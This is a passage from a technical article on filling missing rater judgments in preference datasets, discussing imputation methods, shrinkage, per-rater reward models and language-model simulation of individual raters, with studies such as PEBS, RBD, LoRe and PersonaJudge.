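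### Entering the most likely answer, or drawing one

A choice between A and B has no midpoint, so a developer may fill each empty cell with whichever answer is more likely. Suppose 5 of 100 raters have judged a pair, 3 choosing A and 2 choosing B. Filling the other 95 cells with A raises A's share from 60% to 98%. Without assumptions about the missing raters, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, so this method gives the highest share of A that the data allow.

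The same problem arises in official statistics. *inference with imputed data* uses Manski's figures on family poverty in the United States, where 38% of the 86,038 families interviewed in 2011 had missing data. The poverty rate could have been anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9%. The Census Bureau's imputations gave 17.6%, but another method could have given any other figure in that range.

The developer could instead fill each cell by a random draw with a 60% chance of A. On average, this adds 57 As and 38 Bs and keeps the share at 60%, but many of the Bs go to the wrong raters. Suppose 60 of the raters always choose A and 40 always choose B. A random entry is right 60% of the time for the first group and 40% of the time for the second, or 52% overall, while entering A everywhere is right 60% of the time. Across five pairs, only about 1% of the B raters would get a B every time (0.4⁵), so the table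 would roughly meet the shares standard but lose nearly all the raters who consistently choose B.

Draws can do better than this if the model uses information about the individual rater. If it gives Elif an 80% chance of choosing B, about four in five of Elif's drawn entries will be B.

*Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (van Buuren, 2026) uses a simulation to test how filling in missing values with best predictions affects the tails of a distribution. Each sample had 1,000 cases and two known traits that together explained 20% of the variation in an outcome. Van Buuren hid half of the outcomes, filled them in and measured the share of cases above a cutoff that 10% of the population exceeds. The share fell to 5.4% when values were missing completely at random and to 3.9% when one of the traits affected which values were missing. When values were missing completely at random, 10% of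 the observed outcomes were still above the cutoff, so fewer than 1% of the predicted ones can have been. When the traits explained 80% of the variation, the share fell only to about 9%. Human preferences are hard to predict, so the 20% setting is probably more relevant to them.

Adding random noise to the predictions brought the share back to 10.1% but doubled the squared error, from 0.40 to 0.80. A developer who compares methods by their error on held-out judgments would therefore choose the one that removes the extremes. *Imputation is not prediction* concludes that the method with the lowest error is bad for imputation. That is right for estimating shares or the spread of opinion, but the prediction without noise is still the better choice for a best guess about Elif, so one filled table may not serve both purposes.

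Not every predictive method narrows the spread. In the weaker setting, softImpute, a widely used matrix factorization program, put about 18% of cases above the cutoff, and its squared error was much larger, at about 2.7. These results come from the program's default settings, but they show that a poorly tuned imputer can add false extreme opinions as well as remove real ones.

### Multiple imputation

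A table filled in only once looks as though everyone had answered. Multiple imputation fills it in several times with different draws, and the differences between the copies show how much is unknown. Rubin (1996) explains in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years* that the method is meant to give valid results to people who use a public database but didn't build it and know little about why answers are missing.

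For the pair that five raters judged, the procedure would work like this:

1. Draw a plausible share for A, given that three of five raters chose it. So few judgments are compatible with a wide range of shares.
2. Fill the 95 empty cells by random draws at that share.
3. Repeat both steps to make several complete tables.
4. Compute A's share in each table, and average the results.
5. Combine the uncertainty within the tables with the differences between them.

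The last step uses a formula known as Rubin's rules, which *Why and when multiple imputation works* gives as:

$$T = \bar{U} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

Here m is the number of tables, Ū is the average variance the result would have if every cell were real, B is the variance of the results between tables, and T is the total variance. Suppose A's share in five tables is 38%, 75%, 58%, 80% and 44%, which averages 59%. In squared percentage points, Ū is about 21 and B is 341, so T is about 431 and the standard error is 21 points. An analyst who treated one filled table as real data would report a standard error of only about 5 points. The five real judgments alone give a standard error of 22 points, so multiple imputation has correctly added almost no certainty.

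The method restores the lost spread and corrects the false confidence. If the model has little information about Elif, Elif's cell will hold A in some tables and B in others, so comparing the tables shows that the answer is a guess. A developer who trains on only one of the tables loses this sign of uncertainty.

Multiple imputation does not correct for a wrong assumption about why cells are empty. If the people most offended by a comment skip it, as in the earlier example, every copy of the table will contain too few "offensive" judgments.

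The draws must also account for any group differences the table is supposed to preserve. Pei and Jurgens found a gap of 0.29 points between Black and White participants' ratings of offensiveness. If half the cells in each group were empty and the model ignored race when filling them, the gap would shrink to about 0.15. Filling cells with the best predictions from a known trait does the opposite and overstates the link between that trait and the outcome. In van Buuren's weaker setting, it raised the correlation between the two from 0.48 to 0.60. If the trait were age, people's judgments would seem to follow from their age more closely than they do. With either error, the table would fail the group standard.

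### Shrinkage with real raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to the scores of 1,394 PRISM participants. The method first trains one reward model on everybody's preferences. It then fits a straight line for each rater that converts the model's reward into that rater's scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{reward} + \beta$$

The baseline β is higher for raters who score everything generously, and the slope α is larger for raters who use more of the scale. Finally, the method shrinks each rater's slope and baseline toward the average, using the same kind of weight as above.

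Raj tested the predictions on scores hidden from the fitting. The root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight, was 25.52 points with one line for all raters, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 after shrinkage, which is 8.58% lower than with the shared line. Most of this improvement came from giving raters their own lines, and shrinking only the baselines reduced the error by 7.46%. So the method improves predictions mainly by accounting for some people giving higher scores than others. When Raj hid entire conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. This test is closer to real imputation, since most empty cells in PRISM belong to conversations that the rater never took part in.

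Compared with the shared line, PEBS lowered the error for 71.9% of raters and raised it for 28.1%. Raj presents this as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which suits most raters but is wrong for the rare extreme one, and recommends a separate check on minority raters. The check is sensible, but the 28.1% are probably not mainly extreme raters. The shared line treats everyone as average, so it should do best for people who are close to average, as in the first row of the table of errors above. For PRISM, Raj estimates a variance of 115.7 between raters' baselines and a noise variance of about 552. With those values, the shared baseline should have a lower error than PEBS for a rater with 49 scores only if the rater's true baseline is within about 3 points of it, and about 22% of raters should be that close.

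Another of Raj's results fits this explanation. PEBS improved the predicted probabilities of raters' choices between responses by 5.7% on average, but the median change was near zero, and a minority of atypical raters accounted for the gain. The harm to extreme raters should instead show up when shrinkage is compared with fitting a separate line to each rater. Shrinkage did better for 77.3% of raters, and unusual raters may be overrepresented among the other 22.7%. Raj's plot of gains and losses doesn't show whether they are, because it orders raters by how many scores they gave, not by how unusual those scores were.

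PEBS helps much less with raters who prefer different responses. It predicted the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs, exactly as often as the shared line did, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses. If the shared model scores A above B, PEBS will predict that Elif prefers A, however many points it subtracts from both.

Shrinkage can reverse a rater's preferences in the imputed scores. A person who likes what the shared model scores low has a negative slope. If that slope is −2, the average slope is 6 and the weight is 0.5, the shrunken slope is +2, so the rater's imputed scores rise with the shared model's scores, although the real ones fell. After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope.

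Shrinkage did worse than the shared line at around three scores per rater and better from five onward, so Raj advises using the shared line until a rater has given five scores. Before that point, a new rater with unusual views is represented by the average.

These results show that PEBS improves scores by the person standard, bringing them closer to what each person would give. The evidence that it does the same for choices is much weaker. On MultiPref, where raters express preferences on a five-point scale, PEBS lowered the error by only 0.47%.

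### The founding study of filled tables

The founding study of imputation for subjective text data was *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023), in which Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues filled in the missing ratings in six datasets. Two contained judgments about social norms, and the others covered biased posts, hate speech, sentiment and politeness. The three imputation methods were neural collaborative filtering, a variant of matrix factorization, and a shared encoder with one output layer per rater. Matrix factorization had a higher error on held-out judgments than neural collaborative filtering in all six datasets, so the team left it out of the later training experiments.

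The variance among an item's labels fell across the datasets after imputation. The study's appendix has enough detail to see how this happened on one of them, SChem. Its raters judged how much of the world would agree with rules of thumb such as "It's okay to enjoy powdered milk", from 0 for "almost no one" to 4 for "universal". For four statements, the appendix lists the percentage of raters who gave each label before and after neural collaborative filtering filled the empty cells. The percentages are consistent with 50 raters per statement before filling and 100 after, with the real labels unchanged. If so, subtracting the first set of counts from the second gives the labels that the model added.

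| Statement | Source of labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling a child in classes without permission is hurtful | 50 real | 7 | 27 | 14 | 2 |
| | 50 imputed | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Enjoying powdered milk is okay | 50 real | 1 | 8 | 26 | 15 |
| | 50 imputed | 0 | 0 | 38 | 12 |
| Finding proof of suspected cheating is good | 50 real | 0 | 8 | 32 | 10 |
| | 50 imputed | 0 | 0 | 46 | 4 |
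| People shouldn't betray those close to them | 50 real | 0 | 0 | 22 | 28 |
| | 50 imputed | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Labels chosen by fewer than one in five of the real raters make up 26 of the 200 real judgments and none of the 200 imputed ones. Four statements are a small sample, but the study includes them only as examples in a prompt, so nobody seems to have picked them to show this effect.

The team measured disagreement as the share of labels that differ from the most common one, and it did not always fall along with variance. It fell from 46% to 33%, from 48% to 36% and from 36% to 22% on the first three statements, but rose from 44% to 47% on the last. On that statement, the real raters had split almost evenly between two neighboring labels, and the imputed labels made the split slightly more even. Disagreement can also rise when an item starts with very few raters. If two people judged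 it and agreed, its disagreement is zero, and a single different imputed label will raise it.

The team measured the overall change in the shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. The average divergence for neural collaborative filtering was 0.03 on SChem and 0.58 on the sentiment data. The shared encoder changed the shares least on the sentiment data and the biased posts, so no imputer was best on every dataset.

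SChem had an advantage in this comparison because half the labels in its filled columns were real. Most items in the sparser datasets had only a few raters, so nearly all the labels in their filled columns were guesses. But the original shares in those datasets were also rough. With three raters, a label's share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a good imputer would have to move away from those figures. These results therefore test only loosely whether imputation gets the shares right. A stricter test would hide half of SChem's real labels and check whether imputation recovered the shares from all 50 raters.

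### Training on the filled tables

Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues then trained the shared-encoder model on original and filled tables and compared its predictions of individual judgments. They scored the predictions by weighted F1, which measures how well a model finds the cases of each label without overusing that label, and gives common labels more weight. A perfect score is 1.

Imputation generally lowered prediction scores. On hate speech and SChem, the scores for individual judgments fell by at most 0.01. On politeness, where the model also predicted the majority vote, the majority-vote score fell from 0.38 to 0.22 with neural collaborative filtering and to 0.34 with the shared encoder. One reason may be that the team tuned neural collaborative filtering by its error on the training data, which rewards memorization.

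The shared encoder's results also show why adding rows of data doesn't always add information. The team used one copy of the model to fill the table and trained a second copy on the result. The second copy was trained on many more labels, but all the new ones were the first copy's predictions.

The results for individual judgments, split by how much the real raters disagreed about an item, come closer to the question of minority views.

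| Dataset | Disagreement | F1, original table | F1, filled table | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Low | 0.481 | 0.352 | −26.8% |
| | Medium | 0.293 | 0.203 | −30.7% |
| | High | 0.193 | 0.121 | −37.3% |
| Hate speech | Low | 0.965 | 0.968 | +0.3% |
| | Medium | 0.721 | 0.654 | −9.3% |
| | High | 0.717 | 0.654 | −8.8% |
| SChem | Low | 0.608 | 0.604 | −0.7% |
| | Medium | 0.590 | 0.581 | −1.5% |
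| | High | 0.404 | 0.394 | −2.5% |

The team describes the drop as fairly consistent across levels of disagreement, apart from the small gain on hate speech. In absolute terms, the politeness score fell most on items that raters agreed about. Relative to the starting score, though, low-disagreement items did best in all three datasets. The hate speech results look most like the pattern expected if imputation mainly added common answers, with a slight gain where raters agree and a clear loss where they don't. The SChem differences are too small to mean much, because scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between repeated tests.

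This experiment tests the person standard, but only indirectly for minority raters, because the scores on disputed items combine majority and minority judgments. The study reports no comparisons between demographic groups, so it doesn't test the group standard.

### When imputed examples helped

Imputation did help in one experiment, in which ChatGPT predicted the judgments of the 30 least active raters in each dataset from examples of their earlier ones. These raters had generally given far fewer than 30 judgments, so imputation could supply a longer list of examples. With imputed examples in place of real ones, F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.60 on sentiment and from 0.49 to 0.65 on the second set of social norms. It rose by 0.03 or less on SChem, biased posts and hate speech, and fell from 0.14 to 0.07 on politeness.

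This is weak evidence. If each rater supplied one test judgment, one more correct answer would raise accuracy by 3 points, so three of the five gains could come from about one answer each. The team also tried many prompt wordings and reported the best score for each condition, which favors lucky results.

A follow-up experiment with the most active raters compared imputed examples with real ones used in the same places. Real examples did better on three datasets and imputed ones on the other three, by less than 0.02 each time. The researchers conclude that results for inactive raters probably improved because there were more examples, not because the examples were imputed.

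If guesses about a person work about as well as that person's own judgments, ChatGPT may be learning which labels are common in the dataset and very little about the individual. Two other results suggest this. Adding an inactive rater's real examples to the imputed ones helped only on the politeness dataset. When ChatGPT saw examples from three raters and had to predict one rater's judgments, imputed examples lowered F1 from 0.65 to 0.59 on biased posts and from 0.43 to 0.31 on SChem. That task depends more on telling raters apart, which a developer would need to do to preserve a minority rater's views.

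### Raters who often disagree

In a much larger follow-up, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets and examined error rater by rater. For each rater, they calculated how often other raters of the same items gave a different label. They compared this disagreement rate with the squared error in predicting the rater's held-out judgments, divided by the square of the rating scale's range.

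Raters who disagreed more were harder to predict. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a 100-point scale, that is 250 squared points, which would raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30. The pattern did not depend on any one family of algorithms.

The number of judgments a rater had given made no clear difference, although we would expect one from the shrinkage formula. This may be because the analysis weighted each rater in proportion to their number of held-out judgments, so people with very few judgments barely counted. Active and inactive raters may also differ in other ways. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold their data are unlikely to get much worse predictions, but note that a correlation cannot confirm this.

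Their measure of disagreement does not distinguish minority raters from careless ones. Someone who clicks at random also disagrees with others, and no model should be able to predict those judgments, so part of the extra error may come from noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) separates minority disagreement from noise in a simulation where the minority group has its own correct labels and a quarter as much data as the majority. As the groups disagreed more often, existing methods for combining labels stayed accurate for the majority but became less accurate for the minority. NUTMEG's own method, which looks for systematic differences between groups, recovered both sets of labels. But it can also fail on an item with very few minority raters, because their dissent then looks like spam.

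Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions write guidelines that increase agreement among raters. This makes sense when raters disagree because the task is vague, but when they disagree because they hold different views, such guidelines would improve the accuracy figures by reducing the number of minority judgments collected.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes assigning more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus. This would collect more real judgments where imputation is least reliable. But the study's models predicted disagreement from the item alone and often underestimated how opposed opinions were on the most divisive items, so some of those items would still get too few raters.

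## Checking whether a model has learned individual raters

A model can store separate numbers for every rater and still predict the same choices for all of them. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this, because most of it comes from tastes that raters share. Suppose 90 of 100 raters pick the more detailed response 70% of the time, and the other ten pick it only 30% of the time. A model that predicts "more detailed" for everybody would be right 66% of the time, and one that predicts each rater's usual preference would be right 70%. Overall accuracy rises by only four points, but accuracy for the ten minority raters rises from 30% to 70%.

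### Three comparisons

An accuracy of 66% therefore means little until we know how simpler predictions do on the same held-out judgments. Three comparisons help:

1. Predict with the population term alone, which is the part of the model that all raters share. If accuracy stays the same, the per-rater terms added nothing.
2. Predict each rater's judgments with another rater's term. If Ana's term predicts Elif's choices as well as Elif's own does, the terms don't distinguish the two.
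3. Predict each rater's own most frequent answer. Someone who calls nearly every conversation safe is easy to predict without any model of what they find unsafe.

All three are easy to misread. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history, and then changed that history.

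| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, same model | 74.5% |
| None, separate model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Removing the history lowered the model's score by 4.8 points, but a model trained without histories scored only 2.3 points below the original. A model that always had a history in training does badly without one, so removing it exaggerates how much the history helped.

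Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, mostly because the random user's history covered different subjects. The category labels of the six articles, without their text, reproduced 86% of that gap. Using a similar user's history lowered the score by only 3.6 points. In another test, on users the model had not trained on, the gap between the user's own history and a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. A large drop after a random swap can therefore result from the change of topic.

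Predicting each user's most frequent category in the training data was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for predicting the most common category overall. A lookup table is therefore enough to gain about 20 points. This per-user baseline matters most for ratings, because people differ in how generous or strict they are. When raters choose between two responses in random order, usually picking A doesn't reflect a preference, and the equivalent habit would be something like picking the longer response.

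### Splitting the population from the individual

Eldagla and colleagues built a model that makes the first two comparisons easy. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), starts from LoRe's formula, in which a rater's weights determine how much each shared direction counts, and splits those weights in two:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and the per-rater term δ is rater u's departure from it. Setting every δ to zero leaves an ordinary reward model with one score for all. Training fits both terms and the shared directions V together, with a penalty on each term:

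$$a\,|V\bar{w}|^2 + b \times \text{average of } |V\delta_u|^2 \text{ over all raters}$$

The values a and b set the strengths of the two penalties, and the second penalty shrinks each rater toward the population. The team chose these strengths using validation data. For their later analyses, they used 0.01 for the population term and 10 for the per-rater terms. Ten was the largest value in the original search, which suggests that the per-rater terms may not have been helping much.

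The team selected 200 raters from Community Alignment who had judged in English and had at least 50 usable pairs each, with a median of 225. PRISM supplied 1,029 raters and 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per rater. A frozen reward model, Skywork, turned each response into a list of 4,096 numbers.

On Community Alignment, RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three points more than Skywork did without any fitting. All of that gain came from the population term. Removing the per-rater terms changed accuracy by 0.07 points, or about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. The difference between using a rater's own term and using another rater's was also about zero on both datasets.

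The penalty doesn't explain this result. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the per-rater terms never helped. They also found no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. However, the pair counts overstate how much data these raters provided. A Community Alignment rater picks the best of four responses, so each choice presumably yields up to three pairs, and 200 pairs would come from only about 67 choices.

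The results were no better for new raters. To test this, the team fitted the model's shared parts on 140 raters, froze them, and fitted a per-rater term for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new rater | Population term alone | With a per-rater term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
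| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

The average gain could be near zero even if a few unusual raters benefited. If one rater in 20 gained ten points, average accuracy would rise by half a point, which would probably have been detectable. If only one in 100 gained that much, the average would rise by 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Eldagla and colleagues don't report the gains for each rater, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit for a very small minority.

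### Planting a signal

When per-rater terms add nothing, either the data contain little individual taste or the method can't detect it. One way to tell which is to plant a known preference in the data and see whether the method recovers it.

The first test used the 60 constructed raters described earlier, who all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. If each rater had instead judged responses written to suit that rater, a shared direction could have predicted choices by detecting the tailored response. In one run, a shared direction predicted 52% of choices and each rater's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another rater's, while the difference was about zero for real raters. The constructed raters were easier to predict than people, however, because they never contradicted themselves and the team left out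 pairs that these raters were nearly indifferent about.

For the second test, Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's real embeddings. They picked a direction, removed the existing preference along it, and added an artificial one that pointed one way for half the raters and the opposite way for the rest. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the added signal to 0.83 with it. Fitting a separate direction to each rater reached 0.88, while a single shared direction stayed at 0.57. Without the added signal, the separate directions had done worse than the shared one, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.57.

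So 15 pairs are enough to find a very strong preference of this kind. The planted signal was half the length of the median difference between two embeddings. Along a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, two embeddings typically differ by only about 1/64 of their full difference, so the signal was about 32 times as large. The test also can't show whether Skywork's embeddings leave out something that real raters care about, because the team added the signal after Skywork had embedded the text.

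### LoRe's corrected results

The null result conflicts with Bose and colleagues' published results on PRISM, where LoRe, with only about four training examples per rater, reached 71.0% accuracy against 62.5% for a shared model. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model could identify the chosen response by its formatting in both the training and held-out data, and it scored about 98%. With both responses formatted alike, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as Skywork without any fitting.

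Eldagla and colleagues report that, in private correspondence, the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy to this bug. Their report is the only record of that reply, and the explanation does not fully account for the published results. LoRe's published score was 71.0%, not 98%, and a shared model scored only 62.5%, though it could have used the brackets just as easily. The code behind the published table may have differed from the released version. Either way, the 71.0% is not good evidence that LoRe learned individual tastes.

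Other reruns had similar results. Lee and colleagues, in the comparison above, found that LoRe and the shared model performed equally well on PRISM. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, 2025) tested seven personalized models on PRISM, and all of them scored below a shared one. The shared model scored 77.9%, the best personalized model 74.3%, and two versions of LoRe 66.0% and 67.2%. A second version of the shared model, which averaged the reward over every word fragment, scored only 62.1%, so the margin depends heavily on how the shared model works. Rezk and colleagues attribute earlier positive results partly to released code that doesn't reproduce them and to missing comparisons with shared models.

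In the same study, personalized models did much better on TL;DR summaries, where LoRe reached 82.6%, PAL 87.0% and the shared model 73.7%. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in that dataset as simple and binary, and each training rater supplied about 2,100 preferences. These methods can apparently learn individual preferences when those preferences are simple and there is a lot of data from each rater.

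### Reported gains on PRISM

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported a gain over a shared model on PRISM. Their language model reads three of a rater's earlier choices and describes what that person probably wants in a response to the current prompt. It then turns the description into weighted criteria and scores each response against them. It correctly predicted 65.3% of choices, compared with 63.3% for a shared Bradley–Terry model. Averaging 16 of these scorings with eight based on similar raters raised accuracy to 68.1%. Three other personalized models, including PAL, scored between 56.7% and 58.3%, well below the shared model.

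The two-point gain may come from P-GenRM's reasoning in writing before it scores, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't do, rather than from knowledge of the rater. A fairer comparison would train P-GenRM in the same way without any history. The study comes closest to this in a preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 on 15% of the PRISM data. o3 scored 62.4% with no information about the rater and 64.0% when it first wrote a description of the person. Adding the rater's own statements of what they wanted from an AI raised the score to 66.2%.

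P-GenRM's test data also favored personalization. They came from a benchmark made by filtering PRISM for choices that seemed to depend on individual taste, which left 720 raters. Gains on this benchmark are likely to be larger than gains on all of PRISM.

A result from P-GenRM resembles the comparison with another rater's term. Accuracy was 65.8% when the model used eight scorings based on the rater's own history, and 57.7% when it used only the eight based on similar raters. This suggests that the rater's own history matters. But 57.7% is also below the shared model's accuracy, so part of the gap probably arises because a mismatched history does harm, as in the news experiment.

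Yu and colleagues reported a larger gain with EXACT, which describes a rater by attributes such as "concise" or "empathetic". For each new prompt, it finds the most similar earlier prompt and retrieves the attributes that fit the rater's choice there. With one language model, it raised accuracy on PRISM from 57.2% to 66.6%. Each run used only ten raters with about 20 pairs each and held out a fifth of the pairs, so it tested about 40 judgments. The reported standard deviation between runs was 0.98 points, far less than the seven or eight we would expect from so few judgments. They also split the data by pair, not by prompt, so the most similar earlier prompt could be the test prompt itself. Their main comparison did not include a shared reward model or another rater's attributes as baselines.

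*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding users' past interactions to a reward model's input made the model less accurate.

### Does equal accuracy across groups protect minorities?

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether P-GenRM worked as well for small groups of PRISM users as for large ones. They sorted its written descriptions of raters' preferences into 50 clusters, which held between 18 and 930 samples each. Average accuracy was 0.6532 when they weighted samples equally and 0.6521 when they weighted clusters equally. They conclude that the model does not overfit to the majority.

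The two averages are nearly equal, so accuracy hardly depended on cluster size, but the model may still have missed minority views. If people in every cluster chose the more popular response 65% of the time, a model that always predicted that response would score 65% in each cluster. The two averages would match, but the model would get every dissenting judgment wrong.

A small cluster is not necessarily a group of minority raters either. It could be small because few people asked about its subject. One person can also appear in several clusters, because the clusters come from the model's own descriptions, which change with the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the cluster sizes count test judgments, chance alone would produce about that much variation, so the clusters may differ little in how predictable their members are.

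The same check on a shared model gives better evidence. A 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 63.4% overall but 60.6% when every cluster counted equally, so it did worse in the smaller clusters. P-GenRM had no such drop, so it may handle unusual requests better, even if the clusters don't correspond to minority raters.

A more direct test would measure accuracy only on judgments where a rater disagreed with most other raters of the same item. Choi and colleagues did something similar with constructed users when they separately scored the pairs on which their two groups disagreed. This test can't be run on PRISM because no two participants judged the same response, but it could be run on the shared prompts in Community Alignment.

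### Why the per-rater terms may add nothing

The null result could come from too little data, from the embeddings or from the form of the per-rater term.

Lack of data is a plausible explanation for PRISM, where 15 pairs could easily be too few to reveal a subtle taste. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, because accuracy didn't improve even for the raters with the most pairs. Still, about 67 choices may be too few if people are inconsistent and their tastes differ only slightly.

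Fixed embeddings could hide tastes that the data contain. Skywork was trained to produce a single score, so its training probably did little to preserve features that matter to only a few people. RBD also reduces the 4,096 numbers in each embedding to a handful of shared directions, which mostly reflect what helps predict the whole population. Using more directions, up to 20, didn't help, though. Lee and colleagues retrained the language model instead of freezing it, and their best method still gained only 1.7 points on PRISM. Better embeddings might help a little, but these results give no reason to expect a large improvement.

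The per-rater term may be too simple, since RBD gives each person the same fixed direction on every subject. Yu and colleagues argue that tastes change with the topic, and found that looking up attributes by prompt worked better than giving each rater a single set. If someone wants short answers on some subjects and detailed ones on others, a fixed term for length may end up near zero. P-GenRM's results fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3 a new description of the rater for each prompt, it scored 63.9% on PRISM, compared with 58.5% for a fixed description. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of topic.

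Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these data with these embeddings. PRISM and Community Alignment may well contain real individual tastes. But a developer can only fill cells with what a model has recovered, and for these two datasets that is mostly the population's taste.

### What this means for filled cells

If a developer uses RBD to fill the Community Alignment table and the per-rater terms add nothing, Ana, Bo and Elif get practically the same predicted choice on any given pair. The filled table appears to hold the opinions of 200 people, but its imputed cells repeat a single set of predictions for all of them.

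The population term correctly predicts about 67% of real judgments, so roughly a third dissent from it. Filling the imputed cells with the most likely answer would remove nearly all of that dissent. If the answers were drawn at random instead, Elif would be no more likely than Ana to receive a dissenting judgment.

Group differences would also disappear from the imputed cells. Only the real judgments would still show them, and in PRISM those fill 0.07% of the table.

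Before filling any cells, a developer should test on held-out judgments whether each rater's own term predicts better than the population term and the terms of similar raters. If it doesn't, the developer should label that rater's imputed cells "population prediction". These cells may still be useful for training a reward model with one score for everybody, but they are not evidence about what that rater thinks.

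## Simulating a particular rater with a language model

LoRe and RBD learn about Elif only from which responses Elif chose. A language model can also use Elif's reasons, a profile, or a statement of what Elif wants from an AI. It needs no extra training because all of this goes into the prompt. The simulated rater stands for a real person, and its judgments go into that person's row, so this is a form of imputation.

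A typical test has four steps:

1. Divide a person's judgments into a pool of examples and a set of held-out judgments.
2. Write a prompt with some of the examples, any reasons or profile, and one held-out item, and instruct the model to judge the item as this person would.
3. Compare the model's answer with the person's.
4. Repeat for many items and many people.

A profile is only useful if it distinguishes the rater from others. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a Llama model wrote profiles of raters who scored whether two questions meant the same thing. One profile says that the rater tends to give high scores to questions that paraphrase each other, which describes the task and would fit any competent rater.

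### The PersonaJudge experiment

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which information about a person most helps a language model simulate their judgments. Its 32 raters were professional annotators who compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. One task was to pick the more helpful response, and the other was to pick the more harmless one. Each task had 700 conversations and 21 raters, and ten people did both tasks. Three raters judged each conversation, and each rater judged 100 conversations per task, for 4,200 judgments in total. Raters could choose A, B or "neutral", and they chose neutral in 31% of helpfulness judgments and 44% of harmlessness judgments.

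The website recorded clicks, scrolling and pauses while the raters worked. Afterwards, the raters watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. Each judgment took just under a minute, and each explanation took about five minutes. From this data, the researchers could build four kinds of example: the judgment alone, the judgment with the activity record, the judgment with the spoken reasons, or all three.

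The simulation reaches a judgment in two steps:

1. The model reads examples labeled "has a preference" or "no preference" and predicts which label fits the new pair. If it predicts "no preference", the simulated judgment is neutral.
2. Otherwise, the model reads examples in which the rater chose A or B, and predicts A or B.

Even with the same two steps, which make neutral a separate decision, the four models chose neutral at most 4% of the time without examples. Examples raised this to between 10% and 20%, still far below the raters' own rates.

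For each rater, He and colleagues drew examples from 40 judgments and tested predictions on the other 60. They tried one, two, four and eight examples with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier. With four kinds of example, this makes 64 combinations. The table shows the percentage of judgments predicted correctly, averaged over models and numbers of examples.

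| What the examples contain | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Judgments | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Judgments and clicks | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Judgments, clicks and spoken reasons | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Including reasons improved the simulation of the rater, while including click records, at least in the raw form used here, made it worse. Increasing the number of examples from four to eight made almost no difference.

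The best combination overall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons. It raised accuracy on harmlessness by 9.9 points, from 48.2% to 58.1%, and on helpfulness by 5.8 points, from 50.0% to 55.8%. The 9.9-point gain is the largest of 64 noisy ones, so some of it is probably luck. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only three combinations on harmlessness and none on helpfulness differed significantly from the same model without examples.

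The gains were also uneven. Averaged over all kinds and numbers of examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on harmlessness rose by two points, but it fell for 12 of the 21 raters. Without one rater, for whom accuracy rose from 18.3% to 63.1%, the average change is zero. This rater presumably chose neutral on most pairs, which the models almost never do unprompted. For the 11 raters whose choices Claude had already predicted correctly more than half the time, accuracy fell by an average of seven points. So examples can convey an unusual habit if it is simple enough, but they can also make the simulation worse for people whose judgments were already easy to predict.

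### What simpler predictions achieve

Examples might help just by showing the model what the task looks like, so He and colleagues compared each simulation with ones built from other raters' examples. A rater's own examples gave 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness, while other raters' examples gave 45.0% and 47.1%. Using the right person's examples therefore added about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness.

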